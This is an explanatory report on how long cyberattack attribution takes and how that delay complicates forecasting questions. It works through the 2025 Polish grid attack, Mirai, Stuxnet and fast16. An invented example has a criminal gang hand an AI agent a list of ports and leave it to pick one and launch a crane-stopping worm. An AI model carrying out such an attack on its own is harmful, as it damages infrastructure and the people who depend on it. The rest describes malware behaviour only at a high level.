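# How long it takes to learn who built malware and why, and what the delay does to forecasting questions about AI

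## What attribution has to establish, and when the clock starts and stops

In computer security, attribution means establishing who is responsible for a piece of software or an attack. It can take investigators days or years, and sometimes they never succeed. The delay is a problem for forecasting platforms, which are websites where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the platform declares what happened. Some questions on these sites are about attacks by a particular government, or attacks carried out largely by an AI system, and the platform can't declare the answer to be Yes until somebody has named a culprit.

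*In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) opened on 4 October 2024, as part of a crowd-forecasting programme that the research organisation RAND has since shut down. The question would resolve Yes if a NATO government, security researchers or another reputable source reported that a Russian government cyberattack on energy or transport infrastructure in a NATO country had caused physical effects. These included damage to equipment and shutdowns or other effects on a power grid. When forecasting closed on 1 January 2026, the crowd's probability of Yes was 4%.

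Three days before that, on 29 December 2025, attackers had hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. In January Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Russian intelligence services might be behind it but gave no hard evidence, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. Later that month the Slovak security firm ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm, a group that most analysts place inside Russian military intelligence. *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland’s power grid* (Paganini, 2026) quotes ESET as having "medium confidence" in that attribution. On 30 January Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). It described damaged controllers at the farms and reported that the attackers'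 servers and routers overlapped heavily with those of a different group, which the security firm CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear. The FBI ties that group to the FSB, Russia's security service, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. In August 2026 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the same campaign had shut down a steam turbine at a second, smaller plant.

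A RAND administrator who looked at the question on 1 January would have known about the attack but not who was behind it. About two weeks later, a prime minister had voiced a suspicion, and by the end of the month two technical findings agreed on the country but disagreed on the agency. That disagreement hardly matters to a question about "the Russian government", but it would prevent one about Russian military intelligence from being resolved. The effect on the turbine, the plainest physical effect, became public more than seven months after the event, and the criteria set no date by which a report had to appear. The question's window is also odd, since eighteen months from October 2024 runs to April 2026, three months after forecasting closed. In early February 2026, the question's page still listed it as awaiting resolution.

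### The facts inside "who did it"

Malware is software written to damage or disrupt computers, leak information or give an outsider access. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next, usually over a network. A botnet is a collection of internet-connected devices that one person or group controls through malware, for example to make them all flood a website with traffic at the same time.

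Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes three kinds of culprit in an attack: a machine, the person pressing the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, find all three in a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant, which traced a hacking group to China. The machines were servers whose internet addresses Mandiant listed. One of the people used the alias "ugly gorilla", which Mandiant matched to a man called Wang Dong. The responsible party was a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Identifying the responsible party is often the hard step, because an investigator may know who typed the commands but not whether he was an employee or a contractor, or whether anybody had told him to do it.

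Malware can also be used by people who didn't write it. EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting a flaw in Windows, reportedly came from the US National Security Agency, and Grindal and colleagues note that Russia, North Korea and Iran later used it. It therefore helps to separate the author, who wrote the software, from the operator, who ran it in a given incident, and the sponsor, who ordered or paid for it. The target is whoever the attackers wanted to hit, though worms often infect others too. The intent is what the author, operator or sponsor meant the software to do. AI systems add the question of autonomy, which is the degree to which the system chose an action without a person instructing, reviewing or approving it.

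An invented case shows how far apart these can be. A student finishes a worm in March 2021 and sells it to a criminal gang, which releases it in March 2023. In September a security firm finds a copy on a freight company's laptops and publishes a description that hardly anyone reads. In January 2024 the worm stops the cranes at a container port and makes the evening news. Within weeks, researchers notice that the code activates only on one make of crane controller. From this they learn the target and much of the intent (to stop cranes rather than steal anything), but they still have no idea who built or released the worm.

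In March 2024 a journalist correctly names the gang. By September most security firms agree, and in March 2025 the police confirm it. The chat logs they have seized contain the name of the student who wrote the malware. They also show that the gang gave a list of ports to an AI agent, a program that can take actions by itself, and left it to pick one and begin. So the malware's author and the agent's autonomy come to light a year after the operator. The sponsor, a rival port, emerges only at the gang leader's trial, which ends in a conviction in March 2026. Whether the case was solved in April 2024 therefore depends on which of these facts the question is about.

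### Five forms of attribution

Public attributions differ in who makes them and what accompanies them. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is a research project that records cyberattacks and the public accusations that follow them. Its *Attribution Tracker* distinguishes five forms of attribution. Most of the examples below come from Eichensehr's *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020).

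- Technical attribution works back from the attackers' tools, techniques and procedures to a likely source. It mostly comes from security companies, in reports that show at least some of the evidence. ESET's finding on Poland is one.
- Unofficial policy attribution is a leak, or an official talking to the press. An Estonian official told the BBC, on condition of anonymity, that the Kremlin had orchestrated the 2007 attacks on Estonia. A reader gets the claim and little to check it against.
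- Official policy attribution is a speech or press release in a government's name, such as the White House statement of February 2018 that blamed the Russian military for the destructive malware NotPetya. It usually carries less evidence than a technical or legal attribution.
- Legal attribution aims at prosecution, or at a public finding that somebody broke a norm, and regularly comes with evidence that others can verify. When the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, the indictment ran to 56 pages.
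- Self-attribution is the attacker claiming the attack, perhaps to frighten a victim into paying. It needs no evidence at all and can be a lie. In 2015 a "Cyber Caliphate" took credit for an attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde, which investigators later attributed to Russia.

Official government attributions sound the most authoritative, but they are thus often the hardest for an outsider to check. Technical evidence can also mislead, because hackers can fake the working hours, language settings and turns of phrase that hint at where they live. According to the US intelligence director's office, which Eichensehr quotes, almost all successful attributions result from the attackers' own security errors. Nobody can predict when an investigator will come across such an error.

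A forecasting question therefore needs to specify what proof of attribution it accepts, such as a press report, a security firm's finding, a government statement, or a conviction. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), on the forecasting platform Metaculus, required the disaster to be "widely" attributed to an AI cyberattack. For the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a formal assessment by a single government or major security firm could be enough to establish attribution.

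### Start dates and end dates

Attribution lag is the end date minus the start date, and both dates are open to choice. The clock could start when the author builds the code, when somebody releases it, when somebody discovers it, or when the wider world notices. It could stop at the first correct public naming, at broad agreement among experts, at an official statement, or at a conviction. For the invented gang at the container port, the sixteen combinations come out like this, in months:

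| Clock starts when | First correct naming (March 2024) | Expert agreement (September 2024) | Official statement (March 2025) | Conviction (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the author finishes the code (March 2021) | 36 | 42 | 48 | 60 |
| the gang releases it (March 2023) | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| a security firm publishes its discovery (September 2023) | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| the port stops and the press notices (January 2024) | 2 | 8 | 14 | 26 |

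Same gang, same port, and the lag is two months or five years.

Unless another start is stated, attribution lag means the time from an incident's public discovery to a public answer on who was responsible. The clock starts at discovery because nobody outside was looking for a culprit before then. A lag counted from when the code was built would measure how well the code was hidden as much as how hard its makers were to find. Databases may have good reasons to choose a different start. The EuRepoC codebook (2023) starts the clock at the first actual or attempted access to the victim's network, such as the arrival of a phishing email, and stops it at the date of each public statement. By that rule, most attributions fall within four months. But CERT Polska found that the attackers had been inside the large Polish plant's systems for a long time before 29 December, and EuRepoC's clock would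 include that time.

The end dates are also hard to fix. A first correct naming can be recognised only in hindsight. If another journalist had named the wrong gang in February 2024, the two stories would have looked equally credible that day. Broad agreement has no date until somebody picks one. Official statements have dates, but governments may never make them. The United States first publicly accused another state of a cyberattack in that 2014 indictment, according to Eichensehr, and hardly any other government did so until 2017. Governments also backtrack. On 2 May 2007 Estonia's prime minister appeared to accuse the Russian government of the attacks on his country. Just over two weeks later the press reported his defence minister as saying that there was not enough evidence of a government role, so it is unclear whether the clock stopped on 2 May.

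A conviction is the firmest point at which to stop the clock, but it takes the longest to reach. Hackers broke into the American credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and a US grand jury indicted four members of the Chinese military for it in early 2020. An indictment is only an accusation, and there will be no conviction to stop the clock if the four never stand trial.

Grindal and colleagues examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 in a list of state-sponsored attacks kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and found no public attribution for 12. Statisticians call these cases censored. They had no attribution when the researchers collected their data, so the researchers know only a minimum lag for each. An average that leaves them out makes attribution look faster than it is. The unattributed share is probably higher for cyberattacks in general, because an incident rarely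 gets onto a list of state-sponsored attacks unless somebody already suspects a state.

### How a forecasting question gets its answer

The written rules that decide how a platform settles a question are its resolution criteria. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, in that forecasters agree to let the platform score them by that text and no other. Among other things the criteria should fix a deadline, the date by which the event, the report of it, or both must have happened for a Yes. (The day on which forecasting closes can be earlier.)

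It matters a great deal whether the deadline covers only the event or also its attribution. Good Judgment Open's *Between 4 March 2022 and 4 September 2022, will a NATO member* (2022) was about a Russian cyberattack that killed at least five people. The deaths, at least part of the attack and the victim government's accusation all had to fall within those six months. The question closed No, with the crowd at 3.85%. If the RAND question had used a similar rule, with a cut-off at the close of forecasting, Poland would have had three days to name Russia. A more lenient design adds a grace period after the deadline, when new evidence about an event that happened before it can still count.

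Someone then has to read the evidence and resolve the question. At RAND, the programme's own team did this and had "sole discretion", according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). At Metaculus, the administrators do it, except on a few important questions whose criteria name a person or panel in advance. Metaculus sometimes reverses a resolution that turns out to have been wrong given the information available at the time. Identifying a culprit two years later may not meet that test, since the original No may have been correct given what was known then. Some questions provide for a second resolution in such cases.

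The answer that the resolver enters determines forecasters' scores. RAND used the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (p − o)², with o equal to 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A forecast of 4% scores 0.0016 if the answer is No and about 0.92 if it is Yes. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer, where higher is better. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 99% earns −0.01 when right and −4.6 when wrong, so a confident mistake lowers a score far more than a confident success raises it. Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe, in this case about the answer the resolver will enter.

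The resolver may also annul the question, which means closing it without a Yes or No and leaving its forecasts unscored. Metaculus labels such a question "Ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. An attack that nobody can attribute by the deadline seems to fit "Ambiguous", unless the question's wording already settles the answer, as it often does. If the criteria require a public accusation and none has been made, the answer is No, whoever was responsible. Metaculus accepts that a heavy burden of proof tilts a question towards No in this way, and allows such questions in certain circumstances, provided that there is a clear route to each answer.

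## Mirai: authors named in four months, convicted in fifteen

Mirai is a worm that infected internet-connected devices, mostly routers, security cameras and digital video recorders, and joined them into a botnet. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, uses the worm's source code to explain how it operated. An infected device contacted random internet addresses. When another device answered, it tried ten logins from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. If a login worked, the infected device sent it to a server, and a separate program used it to install Mirai on the new device and shut down any rival malware there. The botnet's operators could then order its devices to flood a target with traffic, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The botnet reached nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000.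 It peaked at around 600,000 in November 2016, after other people had begun running their own versions.

Mirai's best-known early victim was Brian Krebs, an American journalist who covers cybercrime on his site, KrebsOnSecurity. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the attack began on 20 September 2016 and reached 620 gigabits per second, almost twice the size of any attack previously seen by Akamai, the company protecting the site. Akamai was protecting it for free and the traffic was hurting paying customers, so Akamai dropped the site, which went offline on 22 September for nearly four days.

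Krebs's reporting, the measurements by Antonakakis and colleagues and the court papers give these dates:

| Date | Event | Days from 22 September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2016 | "Anna-Senpai", Mirai's author, boasts about the malware on a hacking forum | −74 |
| 1 August 2016 | First scan for devices to infect | −52 |
| 31 August 2016 | First public reports of Mirai | −22 |
| 22 September 2016 | Krebs's site goes offline | 0 |
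| 30 September 2016 | Anna-Senpai publishes the source code | 8 |
| 21 October 2016 | Attack on the internet firm Dyn | 29 |
| 18 January 2017 | Krebs names Paras Jha and Josiah White | 118 |
| 12 December 2017 | Prosecutors unseal the guilty pleas | 446 |
| 18 September 2018 | Sentencing | 726 |

Counting from Mirai's public discovery on 31 August would add 22 days to each lag, but few people were looking for an author before the attack on Krebs. The defendants entered their pleas under seal on 8 December 2017, and the Justice Department held its press conference on the 13th. The choice between those dates would have mattered for a forecasting question with a deadline of 10 December, when the men had pleaded guilty but the public didn't know.

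### How Krebs got from an alias to a name

*Who is Anna-Senpai, the Mirai Worm Author?* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017) sets out the evidence Krebs gathered in what he described as hundreds of hours of research. It begins with the business of running servers for Minecraft, a multiplayer video game. A large server can earn its owner more than $50,000 a month, and when it goes down, its players move to another. DDoS attacks from botnets like Mirai were therefore a way to take a competitor's customers, and small firms sold protection against them. Robert Coelho, vice-president of one such firm, ProxyPipe, told Krebs that a botnet running Qbot, a forerunner of Mirai, had heavily attacked his customers in mid-2015. Many of them then moved to a rival, ProTraf Solutions.

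ProTraf consisted of its 20-year-old president, Paras Jha, and 19-year-old Josiah White. Several of Krebs's sources had told him that White was the main author of Qbot, and White admitted to Krebs that he had written parts of it, including the code that spread it to new devices. Krebs now had a possible motive and a link to Mirai's ancestor. But White had also released the Qbot code (under threat from another hacker, he said), so anyone could have built on it.

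Krebs then reread Anna-Senpai's posts on Hackforums, an English-language forum where mostly young hackers trade tools. In a July 2016 application to join a group of hackers there, Anna-Senpai had listed six programming languages, all of which were on Jha's LinkedIn profile. Krebs called the two sets of skills identical, though Jha's profile also listed C++ and several web languages. Most of the six languages are common. Go was less so, and the security firm Incapsula had identified it as the language of Mirai's control software.

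An archived copy of Jha's old personal website gave his online handle as "dreadiscool". An account with that name on an anime site listed nine series its owner had watched, including *Mirai Nikki*. Anna-Senpai had told Coelho over Skype that he named the malware after the series. Coelho's business partner also noticed that parts of Mirai looked like code that dreadiscool had posted on GitHub.

A separate lead came from a Gmail address that Anna-Senpai gave for replies in August 2016, when he was trying to get rival botnets shut down by complaining to the companies that hosted their control servers. The security firm Digital Shadows showed in December that somebody had used this address to register a Facebook account under the name "OG_Richard_Stallman". According to its profile, the owner had started a computer engineering course in 2015 at Rutgers University, where Jha was a student. Since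 autumn 2015, somebody using the name og_richard_stallman, among others, had been claiming responsibility for DDoS attacks on the university and telling it to buy DDoS protection.

In July 2016 an anonymous post falsely identified OG_Richard_Stallman as a person living in Turkey. Krebs searched for the Turkish address and phone number it gave and found them in a 2013 post that claimed to expose a Hackforums member called LiteSpeed. LiteSpeed was White's alias, so the reused details linked Anna-Senpai to White.

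The remaining evidence depended on people who knew ProTraf. A hosting company that had once been a ProTraf customer refused an extortion demand from OG_Richard_Stallman and then came under attack from Mirai. The attack hit the true internet address of the hosting company's home page, which the security firm Cloudflare was hiding from the public but which ProTraf knew from working with the hosting company. Anna-Senpai had also distributed Mirai's source code from a web domain bought through Namecentral, an obscure registrar that had handled fewer than three dozen domains in three years. A former colleague of Jha's told Krebs that only five people, including Jha and White, knew Namecentral existed. The colleague said that when he asked Jha in November 2016 whether he was behind the leak, Jha smiled and said yes.

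Only three of these links are technical: the similar code, the attack on the hidden address and the choice of registrar. The last two also needed an insider to explain what they meant. The reused email address, the recycled Turkish decoy, the list of languages and the anime account all came from carelessness. The other links came from people talking, as in Anna-Senpai's long Skype chat with one of his victims and the reported confession. Elliott Peterson, an FBI agent on the case, reached a similar view in a 2019 talk covered in TechTarget's *FBI: How we stopped the Mirai botnet attacks*. He called the group's efforts to stay hidden "incredible" for the most part, but said that its members had bragged to friends and underestimated how much the data around their anonymous accounts would reveal.

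Some stronger technical evidence came out later, when Antonakakis and colleagues traced the first scan, on 1 August, to a single address at a hosting firm called DataWagon. Krebs had already reported that DataWagon's servers ran on internet space claimed by ProTraf. Finding that scan took a tool that journalists don't have, a "network telescope", which records whatever traffic arrives at a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses.

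On 19 January Jha told Krebs that he had neither written Mirai nor attacked Rutgers, and that there weren't enough facts "to definitively point the finger at me". Anyone resolving a forecasting question that day would have had a long circumstantial case by one journalist (himself a victim), a secondhand confession and a denial. That would have been enough if the question could be resolved by a credible press report, but not if it required an official finding. Krebs turned out to be right about both men.

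His January article didn't mention a third man, Dalton Norman of Louisiana. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* describes Jha, White and Norman as having created the botnet together. KrebsOnSecurity gave Norman a narrower role, finding previously unknown flaws in devices so that Mirai could infect more of them. If all three men count as builders, the public took 446 days to learn who built Mirai.

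The FBI may have known who built Mirai much sooner. Jha's former colleague said that by late November 2016 an FBI agent was already texting Jha about Mirai, and that Jha boasted of misleading the bureau. According to TechTarget, the FBI's Anchorage office handled the case because some hijacked devices were in Alaska. Krebs had let Google, which took over protecting his site, give the attack data to investigators. The three men later cooperated to an unusual degree, and the court sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service.

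### What it was for

The attack on Dyn in October 2016 made Twitter, Netflix, Amazon and many other sites hard or impossible to reach for much of a day. Dyn ran part of the domain name system, which translates a site's name into the numerical address that computers use, so its customers' sites could be working and still be impossible to find. Fox 5 NY's *How the Mirai botnet attack is linked to a Minecraft stunt* later recalled fears that these were the first shots of a cyber war, and contrasted the young Americans who wrote Mirai with states such as North Korea, Iran and Russia. The suspicion was reasonable given the size of the attack, but it rested on size alone, and Mirai grew that large by infecting devices whose owners had never changed the password.

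There was already public evidence for a more ordinary explanation. In September the same botnet had attacked the French hosting company OVH, and OVH's founder had tweeted that the target was a Minecraft server. Anna-Senpai gave more direct evidence in a chat with Coelho on 28 September, which stayed private until Krebs published it. He said he rented out parts of the botnet from $5,000 a week, and that the owners of one big Minecraft server were then paying him to hit another, Hypixel, for 45 seconds every 20 minutes. Hypixel's players had just enough time to get into a new game before the next attack disconnected them.

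The court papers confirmed the commercial motive. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2017), Jha admitted that he and his partners had built the botnet to attack business competitors and people they held grudges against, to rent it out, and to extort protection money from hosting companies and others. They had a legitimate business on the other side of the same market. By Krebs's account, Jha and White would attack an organisation and then either demand money to stop or try to sell it ProTraf's protection. Jha also admitted to publishing the source code so that, if police found a copy on his computer, he could plausibly deny being its author. (The agreement dates this to autumn 2017, evidently a slip for 2016.)

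Click fraud can't have been the reason for building Mirai, although press reports of the pleas often listed it as another purpose. In click fraud, hijacked devices imitate people viewing or clicking on adverts, and the advertisers pay for the traffic. Jha pleaded guilty to this in a separate case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2017) for that case, the scheme began in or around December 2016, more than two months after he had published Mirai's code, and he wrote new code for it. It brought in over $180,000. A question about the authors' original intent would therefore have to leave click fraud out.

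It is still unclear who wanted the attack on Krebs, from which the delay is measured. Anna-Senpai told Coelho that a client had ordered it out of anger at the arrest of two Israelis whose DDoS-for-hire service, vDOS, Krebs had exposed two weeks before. He also said he had been away at the time. Peterson's account, which doesn't mention a client, is that the Mirai group attacked Krebs in retaliation for an article about such services. The only source for the client is Anna-Senpai, who owned the botnet and had every reason to blame somebody else. But the group had little cause to avenge vDOS, which Peterson described as part of its chief rival. The plea agreement covers attacks by both the group and its paying customers, so it doesn't settle who was behind this one.

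### Who attacked Dyn

By 21 October anyone could download Mirai, and dozens of people had. To tell the resulting botnets apart, Antonakakis and colleagues extracted the addresses of control servers from about a thousand samples of the malware and grouped servers that had shared a domain name or an internet address. This produced 33 clusters with no infrastructure in common. The original botnet, cluster 1, had attacked Krebs and OVH. The attack on Dyn came from cluster 6.

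Antonakakis and colleagues acknowledge that separate infrastructure doesn't prove separate people, because one person can run two botnets. Their evidence about the target was stronger. The Dyn addresses under attack all belonged to servers that directed traffic to Sony's PlayStation Network, and the attacker's later commands listed Dyn and PlayStation machines together. Other commands that day targeted Xbox Live and companies that host games. The researchers concluded that the attacker was probably after gaming services and took down much of the web by accident. So a likely intent was public in 2017, while the operator was still unknown.

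The guilty pleas that December established who wrote Mirai, but not who used it to attack Dyn. The U.S. Department of Justice said that the three men's involvement with the original variant had ended in the fall of 2016, when Jha posted the code, and that other criminals had used variants since. The DDoS conspiracy that Jha admitted to ran only until 30 September, three weeks before the Dyn attack. Digital Trends noted that nobody had accused him of direct involvement in that attack, and Peterson said in 2019 that the authorities believed it was carried out by others who had obtained the code.

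In September 2019, 1,048 days after the attack on Dyn, KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that, according to multiple anonymous sources, a British hacker known as "Vamp" was principally responsible. No official confirmed the claim. The following June, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of a man they said was Vamp. The charges concerned a string of other botnets (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020), so they lend little support to the claim about Dyn.

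The official explanation came in December 2020, when the U.S. Department of Justice published *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. The individual admitted to building a variant of Mirai with others in September and October 2016. On 21 October they used it to try to knock the PlayStation Network offline, and hit Dyn in the process. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue. The plea confirmed the target that Antonakakis and colleagues had inferred three years earlier. It came just over 1,500 days after the attack, more than three times the lag between the outage of Krebs's site and the guilty pleas of Mirai's authors.

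Even then, the public didn't learn who it was, because the individual had been a minor in 2016 and US law required the department to withhold the name. The department didn't identify the "others" either. The plea was to acts of juvenile delinquency, which federal law doesn't treat as a criminal conviction. Based on the press release, a forecasting question about whether anyone would admit in court to the Dyn attack by the end of 2020 would have resolved Yes, but one that required a publicly named culprit or a conviction would have resolved No.

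## Stuxnet and fast16: purpose read from the code, sponsors never officially confirmed

Stuxnet's makers left hardly any of the personal traces online that let Krebs name Mirai's authors after four months. Researchers still worked out Stuxnet's purpose from its code within five months of its discovery. The press took almost two years to report in detail who had ordered it, and neither of the governments named has confirmed the report.

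Stuxnet is a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. The worm spread between Windows computers, looking for ones that programmed Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. When it found the right controllers, it changed their instructions so that the centrifuges damaged themselves while the operators saw normal-looking readings. On 17 June 2010, the Belarusian security firm VirusBlokAda found a version that had spread beyond Natanz and was crashing computers elsewhere.

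Many of the dates below come from a timeline by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control system security, and from *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a Zero Day article by Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet.

| Date | Event | Months from 17 June 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Somebody registers web domains for controlling Stuxnet | −55 |
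| Autumn 2007 | A recruit of Dutch intelligence installs it at Natanz | about −32 |
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda finds it | 0 |
| 16 September 2010 | Langner points to Iran's nuclear programme | 3 |
| 13 November 2010 | A finding by the security firm Symantec points to centrifuges | 5 |
| 1 June 2012 | The *New York Times* names the United States and Israel | 23 |
| February 2013 | Symantec explains a second method of attack | 32 |
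| September 2019 | The press reports the Dutch recruit | 111 |
| Not yet | Either government acknowledges Stuxnet | over 197 |

Langner first heard of Stuxnet on 15 July, so each lag would be about a month shorter if counted from when specialists like him heard of it.

### How the code gave away the target

Stuxnet infected computers widely but, unlike most malware, did damage only where it found a controller with a particular arrangement of equipment. So researchers could identify the target by working out which plant had that arrangement, even if they knew nothing about the attacker.

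Langner got a copy of Stuxnet on 26 August and by 13 September had published that it was an entirely directed attack. Three days later he wrote that the target appeared to be Iran's nuclear programme, especially the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 26 September he told German television that it could be Bushehr, Natanz or both. A forecasting question on whether Stuxnet targeted Iran's nuclear programme would therefore have had a correct public answer in September, but one that asked which facility it targeted might have resolved to the wrong one.

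The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Forbes* in October 2010 that nobody knew who had written Stuxnet, why, or what it was meant to hit. He thought the Bushehr theory was speculation and that the press had repeated it without Langner's caveats. His criticism was fair at the time, because the theory rested partly on where the infections were and on how tempting a target Bushehr was.

The evidence that answered this doubt came in November. Frequency converters set the speed of electric motors, and Symantec found that Stuxnet looked for converters made by one Iranian and one Finnish company and running at 807 to 1,210 hertz. Few industrial processes need motors that fast, and uranium enrichment is one of them. Symantec also discovered that the attack code manipulated an array of six groups of 31 drives, which Langner confirmed within eight hours. On 15 November he published ways the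 code could destroy centrifuges. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, later supported some of them.

But Stuxnet contained a second attack, written for a different model of Siemens controller. Langner wrongly identified a steam turbine at Bushehr as its potential target. In February 2013 Symantec described an older version, Stuxnet 0.5, with a complete copy of this attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), it closed valves at Natanz in a way that would have seriously damaged the centrifuges. The purpose of the second attack therefore became clear more than two years after that of the first, and after the press had named the sponsors.

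### How the sponsors became known

The code gave much less evidence of who had paid for it. On 14 November 2010 Langner published a profile of the attacker that suggested a coalition of states and limited the suspects to Israel, the United States, Germany and Russia. The list included both countries that most experts now hold responsible, but it could hardly have resolved a forecasting question about either. The next month Jeffrey Carr, a security analyst, still argued in *Forbes* that China fitted the evidence better.

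People with inside knowledge supplied the rest. In January 2011 the *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear complex, and described clues that the worm was a joint American and Israeli project. On 1 June 2012 David Sanger of the same newspaper published a fuller account, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. He reported that the two countries had developed the worm in an operation codenamed Olympic Games, which began under President Bush and accelerated under President Obama. Sanger had spent 18 months interviewing current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would let him use their names.

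Sanger's report appeared 715 days after the discovery, 16 days before a two-year deadline. The attribution was unofficial, but later reporting has mostly added detail to his account rather than contradicting it. According to Zero Day, the sabotage was tested in the United States in early 2006, Bush then authorised the operation, and the code was changed that May. By 2026 the article called Stuxnet a virus created by the US and Israel, without qualification.

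The public took longer to learn who got Stuxnet into Natanz. In September 2019 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and Yahoo News reported that an Iranian engineer had done it for the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service. In January 2024 *de Volkskrant* identified the recruit as a Dutch engineer. So a question about the recruit's nationality could have resolved to Iranian in 2019 and Dutch in 2024.

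Neither the United States nor Israel has formally acknowledged a role in Stuxnet. The American government perhaps came closest when it searched for Sanger's sources. In October 2016 James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, including Sanger. The search suggests that Sanger's story was accurate, since investigators don't usually spend years looking for the source of a false one. But Cartwright's plea concerned only his false statements and didn't confirm who built the worm. A forecasting question that required an official statement from either government would still be unresolved or would have closed No long ago.

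### fast16, from a 2005 build to a 2026 report

Stuxnet's target was clear within months because many people began studying the malware at once. The target of fast16, a sabotage tool of about the same age, took more than twenty years to become clear. The first public analysis of the tool was *fast16* (2026), by Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne and Vitaly Kamluk, a researcher working on the firm's behalf.

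The tool has two main parts. The "carrier", a program called svcmgmt.exe, installs the malware and spreads it to other computers on the network. The driver, fast16.sys, is a program that runs deep inside Windows. The driver's build date is 19 July 2005, and the carrier's is 30 August 2005. Malware authors can forge such dates, but other details are consistent with them. The driver won't run on Windows 7 or later, and the carrier checks for security software made by Sygate, a company that, as The Hacker News points out, Symantec absorbed in late 2005.

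In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The collection included a list of drivers that might turn up on a computer the NSA had broken into. The agency's hackers could use it to see which drivers were friendly and when to pull back to avoid another country's operation. The instruction next to "fast16" was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The leak did not include the program itself, so outsiders had no way to tell what fast16 did.

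Somebody had uploaded a copy of the carrier to VirusTotal, a website where anyone can have a suspicious file checked by dozens of antivirus products and where security researchers can search the results. Guerrero-Saade found it there in 2019. SentinelOne says the search was for early Windows malware with a built-in engine for Lua, a small programming language that several later espionage tools use. The carrier looked like an ordinary Windows service, but its makers had left in it a file path from their build computer that ended in "fast16.pdb". That path connected the carrier to the driver, and both of them to the NSA's list.

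The sources disagree about the upload date. SentinelOne says only "nearly a decade ago". The Hacker News, citing VirusTotal, gives 8 October 2016, while Zero Day gives October 2017. The earlier date is almost certainly right. A threat-intelligence record in MalwareBazaar (2026), a public database of malware samples, dates the driver's first appearance to 10 October 2016, and "nearly a decade" fits nine and a half years better than eight and a half. The earlier date also fits Zero Day's own theory that a member of the Shadow Brokers uploaded the file while the group was threatening to publish the NSA's tools, because the list was already out by October 2017.

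With 2016 as the upload date, the lags come out like this:

| Clock starts when | First analysis (April 2026) | Purpose established (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| the makers build the carrier (August 2005) | 20 years 8 months | 20 years 9 months |
| somebody uploads it (October 2016) | 9 years 6 months | 9 years 7 months |
| the name leaks (April 2017) | 9 years | 9 years 1 month |
| Guerrero-Saade finds the sample (2019) | about 7 years | about 7 years |
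| SentinelOne publishes (April 2026) | 0 | about 1 month |

SentinelOne had been studying the fast16 sample for years before anyone else knew about it. The last row counts only from public discovery, so it misleadingly suggests that security firms worked out the purpose of fast16 faster than that of Stuxnet. One of the detection rules in SentinelOne's report is dated 7 April 2025. If that isn't an error for 2026, the firm had got past the carrier's encryption a year before it published.

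### What fast16 did to a simulation

The carrier copied itself to other machines over Windows file shares, relying on weak or default administrator passwords. To stay hidden, it did not spread if it found any of 18 security products, and it was designed to stay inside the target's network. Spreading within that network also helped the sabotage, because an engineer who doubted a result might repeat the calculation on a second computer and would get the same wrong answer if fast16 was on both.

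The driver sat between the disk and the rest of Windows, where it could change a program's code as the computer loaded it, without altering the file on the disk. It ignored all programs except those built with a particular Intel compiler, which it compared with 101 patterns. SentinelOne searched a large collection of software from the period for these patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more, and the strongest matches pointed to three packages: LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes, impacts and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese suite for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese system for modelling water. One piece of the code that fast16 inserted only did arithmetic on numbers inside the program, so the purpose was evidently to falsify results. SentinelOne suspected that the target was nuclear weapons research, because published work had tied LS-DYNA to Iran, but said it couldn't tell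 what the sabotage was meant to achieve.

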